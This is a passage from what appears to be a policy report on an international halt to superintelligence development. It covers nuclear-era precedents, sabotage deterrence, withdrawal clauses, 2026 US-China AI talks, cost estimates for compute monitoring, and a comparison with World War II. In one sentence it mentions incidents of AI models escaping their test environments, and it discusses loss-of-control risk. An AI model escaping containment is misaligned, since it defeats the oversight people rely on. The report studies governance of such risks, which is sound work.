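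*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States could still deter its enemies with thousands of nuclear warheads. Superintelligence would have no obvious substitute.

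The closest thing to an attempt at an international monopoly was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body own and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its few bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto over punishments, and was already working on its own bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such a monopoly is worth reconsidering for AI because it would need less intrusive monitoring, though countries would give up some sovereignty.

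This finding should lower anyone's estimate of how likely a halt is. It's weaker evidence that a halt is impossible, because there have been only a handful of comparable technologies, and none whose builders expected it to kill them if it worked. How much the historical record matters depends on whether leaders come to see superintelligence as a weapon or as a danger to themselves.

LaRoche and Panda warn that people who use the nuclear record as a model overstate its success. Governments that were determined to build a bomb and could withstand pressure to stop generally succeeded, and the world came close to nuclear war more than once. They also doubt that recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments will produce lasting political pressure. Nuclear diplomacy began after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has had no disaster on that scale. Advocates of a halt have to hope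 that governments will act before one happens, because they think the first such disaster might leave no chance to respond.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Under the draft, the coalition would respond to a superintelligence project first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling the hardware. It could target both members and non-members. Yudkowsky and Soares say this may require military force, and even war if the other side escalates. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

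The precedents suggest that attacks delay nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within roughly a year. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme. A bombed data centre would be harder to replace, since the coalition would control the supply of chips. But a government that expected an attack would scatter or bury its chips, and might expel the inspectors, as Iran has effectively done.

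Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without any halt. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival reach superintelligence first, because the rival would either dominate everyone or lose control of the system. In their view, any state that tried should expect the others to sabotage its project.

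Their ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert attacks that spoil a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think the early steps would usually be enough. Putting data centres underground wouldn't help much, since a buried one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to agree on the steps in advance, keep data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial site by mistake.

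Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, nobody could check compliance, and no threat of force would back it up. The draft halt includes inspections and a threat of force, so only their point about armies applies to it in full. In practice, the halt would have a good deal in common with the deterrence by sabotage that they propose instead. The halt adds a written limit that everyone has agreed to. Without one, a saboteur has to guess which training run is dangerous.

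That uncertainty is the biggest weakness of MAIM. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and each government would have to decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. Acting too early would mean attacking a commercial data centre in peacetime, while after too long a wait it might be too late to deter the rival. The threat also works best against huge, visible projects. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

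Attacking a country that has nuclear weapons is much riskier than attacking one that doesn't. In 1963 and 1964, before China had nuclear weapons, American officials considered bombing its nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. They decided in September 1964 not to attack without provocation, and China tested its first bomb the following month. Today China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

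Someone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can rationally accept some risk of nuclear war to stop it, but someone who puts the danger at 1% cannot. A threat of force also won't deter a country that doubts the other side means it. The coalition could probably enforce a halt on a small country, but enforcing one on the United States or China would depend mostly on both countries wanting the halt to continue.

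### Terms for leaving

Arms-control treaties usually let a member leave, since governments are reluctant to sign something they can't get out of. The table compares the terms of some past agreements with two proposals for AI. (Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty says three.)

| Agreement | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
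| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003, though many states don't accept that it did |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty, 2017 | 12 months | Nobody has left, and no nuclear power has joined |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | |
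| The draft halt | 12 months, and the leaver must help to neutralise its AI clusters | |

Finke looked at eight sets of treaties and found that none specified when the whole agreement would have done its job and should end. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers may train larger models. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances.

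The four months' notice matches the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Members might still be able to leave, because international law allows a country to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider being about to overtake the members would probably qualify.

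Four months' warning gives little protection against a large member. After leaving the agreement, a country with 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's training limit in about seven hours. To prevent this, the draft requires a departing country to help neutralise its chips and keeps it subject to attack if it then races for superintelligence. These terms would be a real safeguard if countries complied, but a major power angry enough to leave would probably refuse. Such harsh terms could also keep it from signing.

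Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend the last year or two preparing to start again at full speed. Five years is also short for a halt that might have to last decades, though governments may find it easier to sign up for five years and renew.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September meeting, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for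 AI in general. The name doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence as this report defines it.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

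On or shortly before 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun and said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

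None of this limits what anyone may train. Trump opposed global regulation of AI during the same visit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Within the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

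The two governments are also still fighting over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. A halt would include export controls like these, but it would need both countries as founders, and the United States is using the controls against China.

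According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump then told reporters that he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he hadn't yet discussed it with his advisers. Such a ban would put more of the world's chips in one country, where a coalition could count them more easily, but it would also give other countries a stronger reason to develop their own.

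Nuclear arms control, which advocates of a halt hope to build on, is weak. The United States and Russia have had no binding limits on their arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but agreed no limits. China still wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. The difficulty of giving up weapons is a strong argument for banning a technology before anyone has it. As Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

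Talks on modest measures can lead to larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. Countries would have to agree on an AI halt much faster, because many forecasters expect AI to outperform people at nearly all tasks in about nine years. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

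## What monitoring costs

Governments that imposed a halt would have to pay for inspectors, monitoring devices and intelligence work. Everyone would also give up any benefits of better AI. The weapons regimes are a good guide to the cost of monitoring but not to the lost benefits, because a weapon like nerve gas had little use outside the armed forces.

### The weapons inspectorates

International weapons inspection is cheap:

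| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | $194 million | About 850, including some 280 inspectors | Over 3,000 inspections and other checks at more than 1,300 sites |
| OPCW | About $100 million | About 500 | About 240 inspections of industry |
| Test-ban organisation | About $130 million | About 300 | About 300 monitoring stations and laboratories |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | About $2 million | 4 | No inspections |

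The IAEA's 2026 safeguards budget is €146.0 million plus $26.5 million, or $194 million in total at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. The workload figures are those the IAEA reported for 2024. The other budgets and all the staff numbers are approximate figures for recent years.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Safeguards cost roughly $14,000 for each of those days, $150,000 a year per site, and less than $900 a year for each of the more than 220,000 bombs' worth of material they cover.

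The four bodies together cost about $425 million a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. At that rate, they spend $425 million in less than five and a half hours.

Governments don't reliably pay for inspections. According to the European Union diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on the United States and China for most of its money, so either could weaken it by paying late.

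### What the budgets leave out

National governments pay for much of the work of controlling weapons. The United States spent about $106 billion on civilian and military intelligence in the 2024 financial year. It doesn't publish how much of that went on finding weapons programmes, but 1% would be more than twice the combined budget of the four international bodies. The US Department of Energy spends about $2.5 billion a year on nuclear non-proliferation, which includes securing material abroad and developing detectors. The Commerce Department bureau that licenses sensitive exports and catches smugglers had a budget of $191 million in 2024 to cover both AI chips and weapons technology.

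Destruction can cost far more than inspection. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in July 2023, after spending roughly $40 billion on about 28,000 tonnes of agent, or $1.4 million per tonne. The same amount would fund all four international bodies for more than 90 years. Contractors had to build special plants to burn or neutralise the agent without harming people nearby. AI chips would be much cheaper to destroy because they can be shredded, but their owners would want compensation.

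### Published estimates for AI

The best-known estimate of the cost of AI monitoring comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote Plan A. In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the cost of developing and manufacturing the initial hardware in the "single-digit billions" of dollars. This would include kits to convert existing data centres so that they could run models but not do big training runs. He thought monitoring equipment might add 0.1% or 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He stressed that his group was uncertain about this and didn't break the figures down.

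The $1–9 billion estimate comes to $25–225 for each of the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, or 0.1–0.7% of the 2025 price of an H100 (about $31,000). That is consistent with Cankaya's target for monitoring equipment, which is less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. But both figures are guesses by people who want governments to build the technology, and nobody has yet bought it in bulk.

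Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing devices on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices. In August 2026, Cankaya reported that researchers were still finishing their papers on the overall design. Cost estimates made before a design exists often turn out to be too low.

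Verifying a simpler agreement might require less new hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Kokotajlo describes the crudest method of verification, in which people go to every data centre and touch the chips to confirm that they are switched off.

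Plan A, unlike a halt, assumes that companies keep building data centres, so most of its monitoring equipment would go into new buildings. At 0.1–1% of $700 billion, the equipment would cost $0.7–7 billion a year. A halt would end much of that construction, leaving mainly the cost of converting existing sites. But it would need more inspectors than Plan A, because the draft allows only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites and also requires research to be policed. There seems to be no published budget for those inspectors, for worldwide checks on chip location, or for a dedicated agency.

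### A rough budget for an AI inspectorate

Without a published figure for the cost of monitoring, the best option is to estimate it by multiplying the number of sites by the number of inspectors per site and the cost per inspector. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from UN advisers, notes that large-scale AI development often takes place in big clusters and data centres. If owners moved their chips into 1,000 monitored sites, the average site would hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses 500 sites as its lower case and 2,000 as its upper case.

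Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for weekends and leave. Ten inspectors per site would keep two on duty at all times, for example one American and one Chinese. The light case assumes that reliable devices do most of the monitoring and that two inspectors per site are enough. That is still about nine times as many per site as the IAEA has. More are needed because a forbidden training run can be over in days.

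Dividing the whole IAEA safeguards budget, including laboratories and support staff, by the number of inspectors gives a cost of about $700,000 per inspector per year. The heavy case uses this figure. The lighter cases assume less travel and laboratory work, which would lower the cost, but inspectors who understand AI data centres may need high pay because they can earn high salaries elsewhere.

| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
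|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored sites | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Inspectors per site | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Yearly cost per inspector | $300,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| **Inspectorate, per year** | **$0.3 billion** | **$5 billion** | **$28 billion** |
| Compared with IAEA safeguards | 1.5 times | 26 times | 144 times |
| Devices ($1, $5 or $9 billion over five years) | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
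| Intelligence work | $2 billion | $11 billion | $21 billion |
| **All monitoring, per year** | **$3 billion** | **$17 billion** | **$51 billion** |

The intelligence row shows the cost if the United States and China each spend the equivalent of 1%, 5% or 10% of the American intelligence budget on searching for hidden AI projects. Export enforcement would barely change the totals, even if governments spent several times what the United States spends on it now.

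The middle case is reasonable only as a planning figure. The heavy case is high partly because it combines three pessimistic assumptions, which may not all hold. Hiring could be a bigger obstacle than money, since the middle case needs 10,000 inspectors and the IAEA has about 280. The total leaves out payments to researchers who lose their work. Paying 5,000 people the $1 million each suggested earlier would add $5 billion a year.

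### Freezing AI and switching it off

The cost to the rest of the economy depends heavily on whether a halt freezes AI at its present level, as the draft would, or switches it off.

A switch-off would be expensive immediately. Cloud companies charge about $1–2 an hour to rent an H100-equivalent. At that price, 40 million of them provide $350–700 billion worth of computing a year. That is probably too high, because some of those chips are idle or worn out, but it also leaves out the value many users get from AI beyond what they pay.

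This gives governments a good reason to develop monitoring devices early. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would take six to 18 months to get a monitored system working, and that without the devices, existing chips would have to stay off until then. Keeping the chips off for six months would cost about $175 billion even at $1 per chip-hour, which is about 20 times his highest estimate for the monitoring hardware.

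A freeze would cost much less at first and might make AI cheaper for customers. Kokotajlo says the leading companies spend perhaps half their computing budgets on research and training. Under a freeze, most of that capacity could serve customers instead. He expects 20 years of using today's models to change society about as much as the internet did. The loss would grow as people went without the better models that companies would otherwise have built.

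### Investment and revenue

A halt would cost less each year than the $700 billion that four companies are committing to data centres this year, because the money, electricity, land and builders could go to other uses. Suppose AI data centres would have earned 15% a year and the next-best investment earns 8%. Moving $700 billion from one to the other would cost $49 billion a year in lost returns.

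The change would still cause financial losses. Half-finished data centres and specialised chip factories have few other uses, and some companies have borrowed heavily to build them. Share prices would fall sharply, since investors are paying for profits they expect from future AI. The largest losses would probably come in the first few years.

Forecasts of future investment are also unreliable. In the most aggressive scenario in *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cumulative spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. At their 2026 pace, the four companies alone would spend that much in under three and a half years, though not all of it on AI. Carnegie Endowment researchers expect companies and governments worldwide to put almost $1 trillion into data centres. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* finds that small changes in the assumed lifespan of AI chips can move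 the total by hundreds of billions of dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past growth continues, the leading system will cost $200 billion in 2030, up from $7 billion in March 2025.

OpenAI was earning more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Kokotajlo estimates that its revenue is growing about threefold a year, which would bring it to about $60 billion by the end of 2026. A freeze would leave much of this revenue in place, at least at first. Developers would mainly lose the chance to automate far more work, which Kokotajlo values at about $40 trillion a year for the whole economy.

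These sums can't be added together, because companies invest to earn revenue, and that revenue is already part of the economic growth that forecasters try to estimate.

### Growth

Economists and AI forecasters disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that it would raise American output by roughly 1% over ten years. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that it could raise world output by 7% over a similar period. *AI in 2040*, from the research group Epoch AI, projects growth of 10% a year by 2035. In the Plan A scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year around 2032 or 2033, even though governments are slowing AI down.

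The table applies each estimate to a $30 trillion economy, about the size of that of the United States. For the last two, it assumes that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI.

| Estimate | Extra output |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | $0.3 trillion a year after ten years |
| Goldman Sachs economists | $2.1 trillion a year after ten years |
| Epoch AI | $2.4 trillion from one year of such growth |
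| Plan A scenario | $25 trillion from one year of such growth |

Under a freeze, businesses could still collect most of the gains Acemoglu estimates, because they come mostly from tasks that models from around 2023 could already help with. A freeze would give up nearly all the growth in the Plan A scenario, which comes almost entirely from AI that doesn't exist yet.

The high estimates also depend on people staying in control of the AI. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, and thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. Someone who shares the fears behind a halt should heavily discount the growth lost to it, because much of that growth would come from the systems most likely to kill everyone.

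### Which cost is larger

On almost any estimate, the opportunity cost of a freeze is larger than the cost of monitoring. A freeze that lowered American output by 0.06% would cost more than the $17 billion a year for monitoring in the middle case, and one that lowered it by 0.18% would cost more than monitoring in the heavy case. Monitoring could be the larger expense only if better AI would have added almost nothing to the economy. Even then, monitoring in the middle case would cost about 2.4% of what four companies are investing this year.

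The IAEA publishes its safeguards budget to the nearest euro, but the estimated cost of an AI inspectorate is almost a hundred times higher in the heavy case than in the light one. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary about as much, and forecasters have no agreed method for narrowing the range. Governments could get a better estimate of monitoring costs fairly quickly by running a trial at one full-sized data centre and counting the people and equipment it took.

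## World War II as an upper bound on the effort

Estimates of what a halt would cost vary widely, so some advocates compare it with something much larger. *The Coalition*, a November 2025 essay from MIRI, compares it with World War II, whose annual cost peaked at more than 40% of American GDP. The comparison is meant to make it easier to imagine governments giving up many of the benefits of AI for a while, even if their economies grew more slowly.

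Yudkowsky and Soares's book also uses the war, though apparently for another purpose. Aaronson's review, which shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the war with the Wright brothers and the Chernobyl accident as history from which the book draws lessons about human attitudes. The chapter on a ban does ask whether humanity can work together at the scale needed, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 13*. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares discussed a ban and cited as one precedent the worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer. Soares is MIRI's president and may well accept the cost comparison, but it is best judged as MIRI states it.

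MIRI's argument combines the claims that a halt would cost less than World War II, that states can bear such costs, and that they would be willing to. The first claim is mostly arithmetic, and it holds for the cost of monitoring but not necessarily for the cost of lost growth. The war is strong evidence for the second. The third has the least support, because Americans paid for the war on this scale only after Japan attacked them.

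### What the war took

The table gives US federal defence spending for each budget year, which then ran from July to June.

| Budget year | Defence spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $1.7 billion | 2% |
| 1941 | $6.4 billion | 6% |
| 1942 | $25.7 billion | 18% |
| 1943 | $66.7 billion | 37% |
| 1944 | $79.1 billion | 38% |
| 1945 | $83.0 billion | 37% |
| 1946 | $42.7 billion | 19% |

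By calendar year, the share peaked slightly above 40% in 1943 and 1944, so MIRI's figure is sound. Britain and the Soviet Union devoted more than half their output to the war in their worst years.

About 16 million Americans, roughly one in eight, served in the armed forces during World War II, and more than 400,000 died. World War I was a much smaller effort. In 1918, the United States had 2.9 million people in uniform and devoted a fifth or more of its resources to the war, according to *Until it's Over, Over There* (Rockoff, 2004).

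In *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (2016), the economic historian Hugh Rockoff examined whether the mobilisation of the 1940s could serve as a model for dealing with climate change, another threat without a human enemy. He reports that American aluminium production rose 6.9-fold and magnesium production 72-fold. According to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, the United States at its peak in late 1943 and early 1944 made almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined.

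The government also ordered people to stop making some things, which is the closest wartime parallel to a halt on AI. Starting in the summer of 1941, it limited and then banned production of cars, trucks, refrigerators and many other durable goods. In October 1942, it closed most gold mines so that the miners could dig for metals that were more useful, and the Supreme Court later refused the owners compensation.

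Officials rationed tyres, petrol, sugar, coffee and meat, and fixed prices and wages. Unions promised not to strike and employers promised not to lock workers out. But civilians ate more meat than before the war, and Rockoff concludes that the country mobilised without seriously damaging living standards. Taxes paid for almost half of the war. The government borrowed or created the rest of the money, and Rockoff believes it did so partly to hide the cost from voters.

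Most companies did well during the war because the government covered their costs and guaranteed them a profit. Rockoff compares this to a gold rush. Corporate profits after tax were higher in every year from 1941 to 1944 than in 1929, a very good year. Car makers that lost their civilian market got contracts for tanks and aircraft instead. An AI developer under a halt could go on selling its existing models, but nobody is proposing to pay it anything comparable to a war contract for giving up the next one. AI developers would therefore have more reason to resist a halt than companies had to resist the war effort.

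### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project produced the first nuclear explosion about two and a half years after work began at Los Alamos. It cost about $2 billion, which Rockoff puts at 0.8% of GDP in 1945. The same share of a $30 trillion economy would be $240 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing nearly three times that much to capital spending this year.

The Manhattan Project's cost reflects what it took to build a weapon, rather than to stop others from building one, so it is a better guide to the AI race than to a halt. A mid-range AI inspectorate and its intelligence work, estimated earlier at $17 billion a year, would take 14 years to cost as much as the Manhattan Project did, relative to the size of the economy.

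The Allies also tried to prevent a German bomb, but spent far less on that than on building their own. In February 1943, about ten Norwegian commandos trained in Britain sabotaged the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which supplied heavy water for German reactor research. The plant was working again within months, so American aircraft bombed it that November. Later, a team of scientists and soldiers followed the advancing armies into Europe and found that Germany had never come close to a bomb.

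Prevention took few resources partly because Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme. The Allies could be sure of Germany's failure only because they occupied the country, which took the entire war. An AI coalition would need similar confidence about countries it hadn't defeated.

### Testing the bound

To show that one cost is smaller than another, a careful researcher overestimates the supposedly smaller one. Coe and Dalton (2023) deliberately overestimated the cost of wars and still found that humanity had spent more on arming for them. A fair test of MIRI's claim should likewise use a high estimate for the cost of the halt and a low one for the cost of the war.

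The shares in the table add up to about 130% of a year's GDP for 1942 to 1945, or 155% with the years on either side. The lower figure is a stricter test. Four years at the peak share of 40% would come to 160%, which overstates the war's cost.

Monitoring would cost far less than World War II did. At 0.1% of GDP a year, 30 years of monitoring would cost a total of 3% of one year's GDP. The heavy case estimated earlier costs $51 billion a year, which would total about 5% over 30 years even if the United States paid for all of it. To match the cost of the war over the same period, monitoring would have to cost more than 4% of GDP, or about $1.3 trillion, every year.

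Suppose a halt also reduced annual economic growth from 2% to 1%. Output would be about 1% lower after one year than it would have been without the halt, and about 18% lower after 20 years. If each year's loss is measured as a share of that year's GDP without the halt, the losses would pass 130% of a year's GDP in the seventeenth year and reach about 195% after 20 years.

The next table shows the same calculation for other losses and lengths of time, rounded to the nearest 5%.

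| Growth lost each year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 25% | 100% | 220% |
| 1 percentage point | 50% | 195% | 415% |
| 2 percentage points | 100% | 365% | 760% |

If AI adds as little to growth as Daron Acemoglu expects, about 0.1 percentage points a year, a halt would cost much less than the war even after 30 years. If AI adds a full percentage point and a halt forgoes all of it, a 20-year halt would cost more than the war. Forecasters don't agree on an upper limit for AI's contribution, so nobody can show that the war is an upper bound on the whole cost of a halt. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think the proposed limits would "tank the global economy".

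But giving up growth hurts less than fighting a war. In the example, the economy still grows by 22% over 20 years of a halt, instead of 49%. A war takes away what people already have. The historian Niall Ferguson describes World War II as six years of systematic destruction of people and capital, nearly all of which is missing from American spending figures. A government would surely prefer slower growth to a war, even where the slower growth appears to cost more.

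### Able and willing

The Cold War is better evidence than World War II that states can bear a cost for decades. American defence spending averaged between 7% and 8% of GDP from 1951 to 1990, adding up to roughly 300% of a year's GDP, about twice the cost of World War II. Even a very expensive inspectorate would be easy to afford by comparison.

Rockoff thinks a smaller war is a better comparison for any policy that takes a small share of output every year. The Vietnam War took a little over 2% of American GDP in its costliest year, more than ten times the cost of monitoring in the heavy case. He cautions that the United States was unusually rich and flexible in the 1940s, so its success is weaker evidence about poorer countries. That matters less for a halt, because rich countries and China would have most of the chips and pay most of the cost.

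Willingness is much harder to establish from the war, because a halt would be a precaution and the United States was reluctant to take precautions before it was attacked. In August 1941, with most of Europe under German occupation, the House of Representatives voted to keep conscripts in the army for longer by a majority of one. Neither the government nor the tyre industry would pay for a large stockpile of natural rubber before Pearl Harbor, although it would have been a cheap precaution and nearly all natural rubber came from Asia, where Japan could cut off the supply. Japan did so within months of entering the war, and the United States had to build a synthetic rubber industry in a hurry.

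Rockoff's main reservation about the wartime model is that the mobilisation depended on an overwhelming national consensus. He doubts that people would make the same sacrifices against "an enemy that can't be personified". The pandemic of 2020 suggests that they sometimes will. Governments closed much of their economies within weeks to slow a virus, and American output fell by about 8% in one quarter. But hospitals were already filling up when governments acted, and support for the restrictions declined as the pandemic continued.

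Environmentalists have used the wartime argument before. Lester Brown recalls that a corset manufacturer made grenade belts and a merry-go-round factory made gun mounts, and argues that the world could restructure its economy just as quickly if convinced of the need. Convincing it has turned out to be the hard part, since no government has put its economy on anything like a war footing to deal with climate change.

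Astral Codex Ten's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that people usually wait for better evidence of a threat because they constantly hear that something might be about to ruin the world, from falling sperm counts to dying insects. They can't investigate every claim, and acting on all of them would mean changing everything again and again. This habit of waiting left many countries unprepared for COVID-19. But the review also cites the overpopulation scare, in which governments forcibly sterilised millions of people to avert a disaster that never came.

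Advocates of a halt mostly accept that the will is missing, though Soares thinks this is mainly because people haven't noticed the problem. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should now build the technical and legal means to stop AI development, so that they have the option later. This is sensible when governments are more able than willing to act, and it costs very little by wartime standards.

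Some of the unwillingness would disappear if people's beliefs about the danger changed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who reject a halt because they doubt the danger should ask what they would think of one if they came to believe in it. Many would probably accept large costs. But most of the disagreement is about whether the danger is real, and the war is not evidence on that question.

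### Decades instead of four years

Rockoff calls price controls and rationing "wasting assets". The United States fought for less than four years, yet public support for the controls was already weakening by the end of the war. Manufacturers evaded price limits by dropping their cheapest products, so poorer families had to buy more expensive ones. Black-market meat became common. After Japan surrendered, workers went on strike across the country, ranchers kept cattle off the market while they waited for higher prices, and most of the controls collapsed within about a year.

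Most people would give up much less each year under a halt than they did during World War II, so their patience might last longer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that most people don't keep dozens of advanced chips in their garages and wouldn't notice a ban, except that ChatGPT would change less often. This is plausible for the first few years. People would notice the ban more later if they came to believe that better AI could have cured a disease they had.

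Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a halt to last forever either. In "Can a monitoring regime last forever?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or someone would get round the ban, so humanity needs another way out. They place some hope in biotechnology that makes people smarter, and therefore better at working out how to make superintelligence safe. Nobody knows how long that would take. People in 1942 didn't know how long World War II would last either, but they had a clearer idea of what would end it.

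### Liberty

Wartime governments took away a great deal of freedom. The United States conscripted about 10 million men, censored letters to and from other countries, and interned around 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that a halt would also need strong powers. Most of these would affect far fewer people than conscription or rationing did, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. But the people affected, mainly researchers and chip owners, could be under surveillance for decades. Americans got most of their wartime freedoms back soon after victory, while a halt has no equivalent event that would end the restrictions.

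### Cheap things can still be hard

We can't infer much about how difficult something is from a very high upper bound on its cost. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on four extra nuclear inspections a year, which would have cost almost nothing compared with either country's military budget. MIRI's comparison rules out the objection that states couldn't afford to monitor AI, but this was never the most serious objection.

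Spending more on inspections doesn't make rivals trust each other, but Soares replies that a country can sign a treaty and keep watching the other side. The Cold War offers some support for this. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. According to University of Warwick lecture slides, the reasoning was that each side would be less tempted to strike first if it couldn't block the retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, but satellites could see most of what it restricted, whereas AI is harder to check from outside.

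### Alliances between rivals

MIRI's essay relies more on the alliance that won the war than on the war's cost. It lists seven coalitions in which rivals joined forces against a common threat. The table adds what happened to each coalition.

| Coalition | Rivals in it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League, 481–479 BC | Athens and Sparta | It defeated Persia, and the two were at war with each other within about 20 years |
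| Holy League, 1571–1573 | Venice and Spain | Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans and gave up Cyprus |
| Crimean War alliance, 1854–1856 | Britain and France | It defeated Russia, and by 1859 many in Britain feared a French invasion |
| World War I Allies, 1914–1918 | Russia and Japan | Russia made a separate peace in March 1918, and Japan landed troops in Siberia that year |
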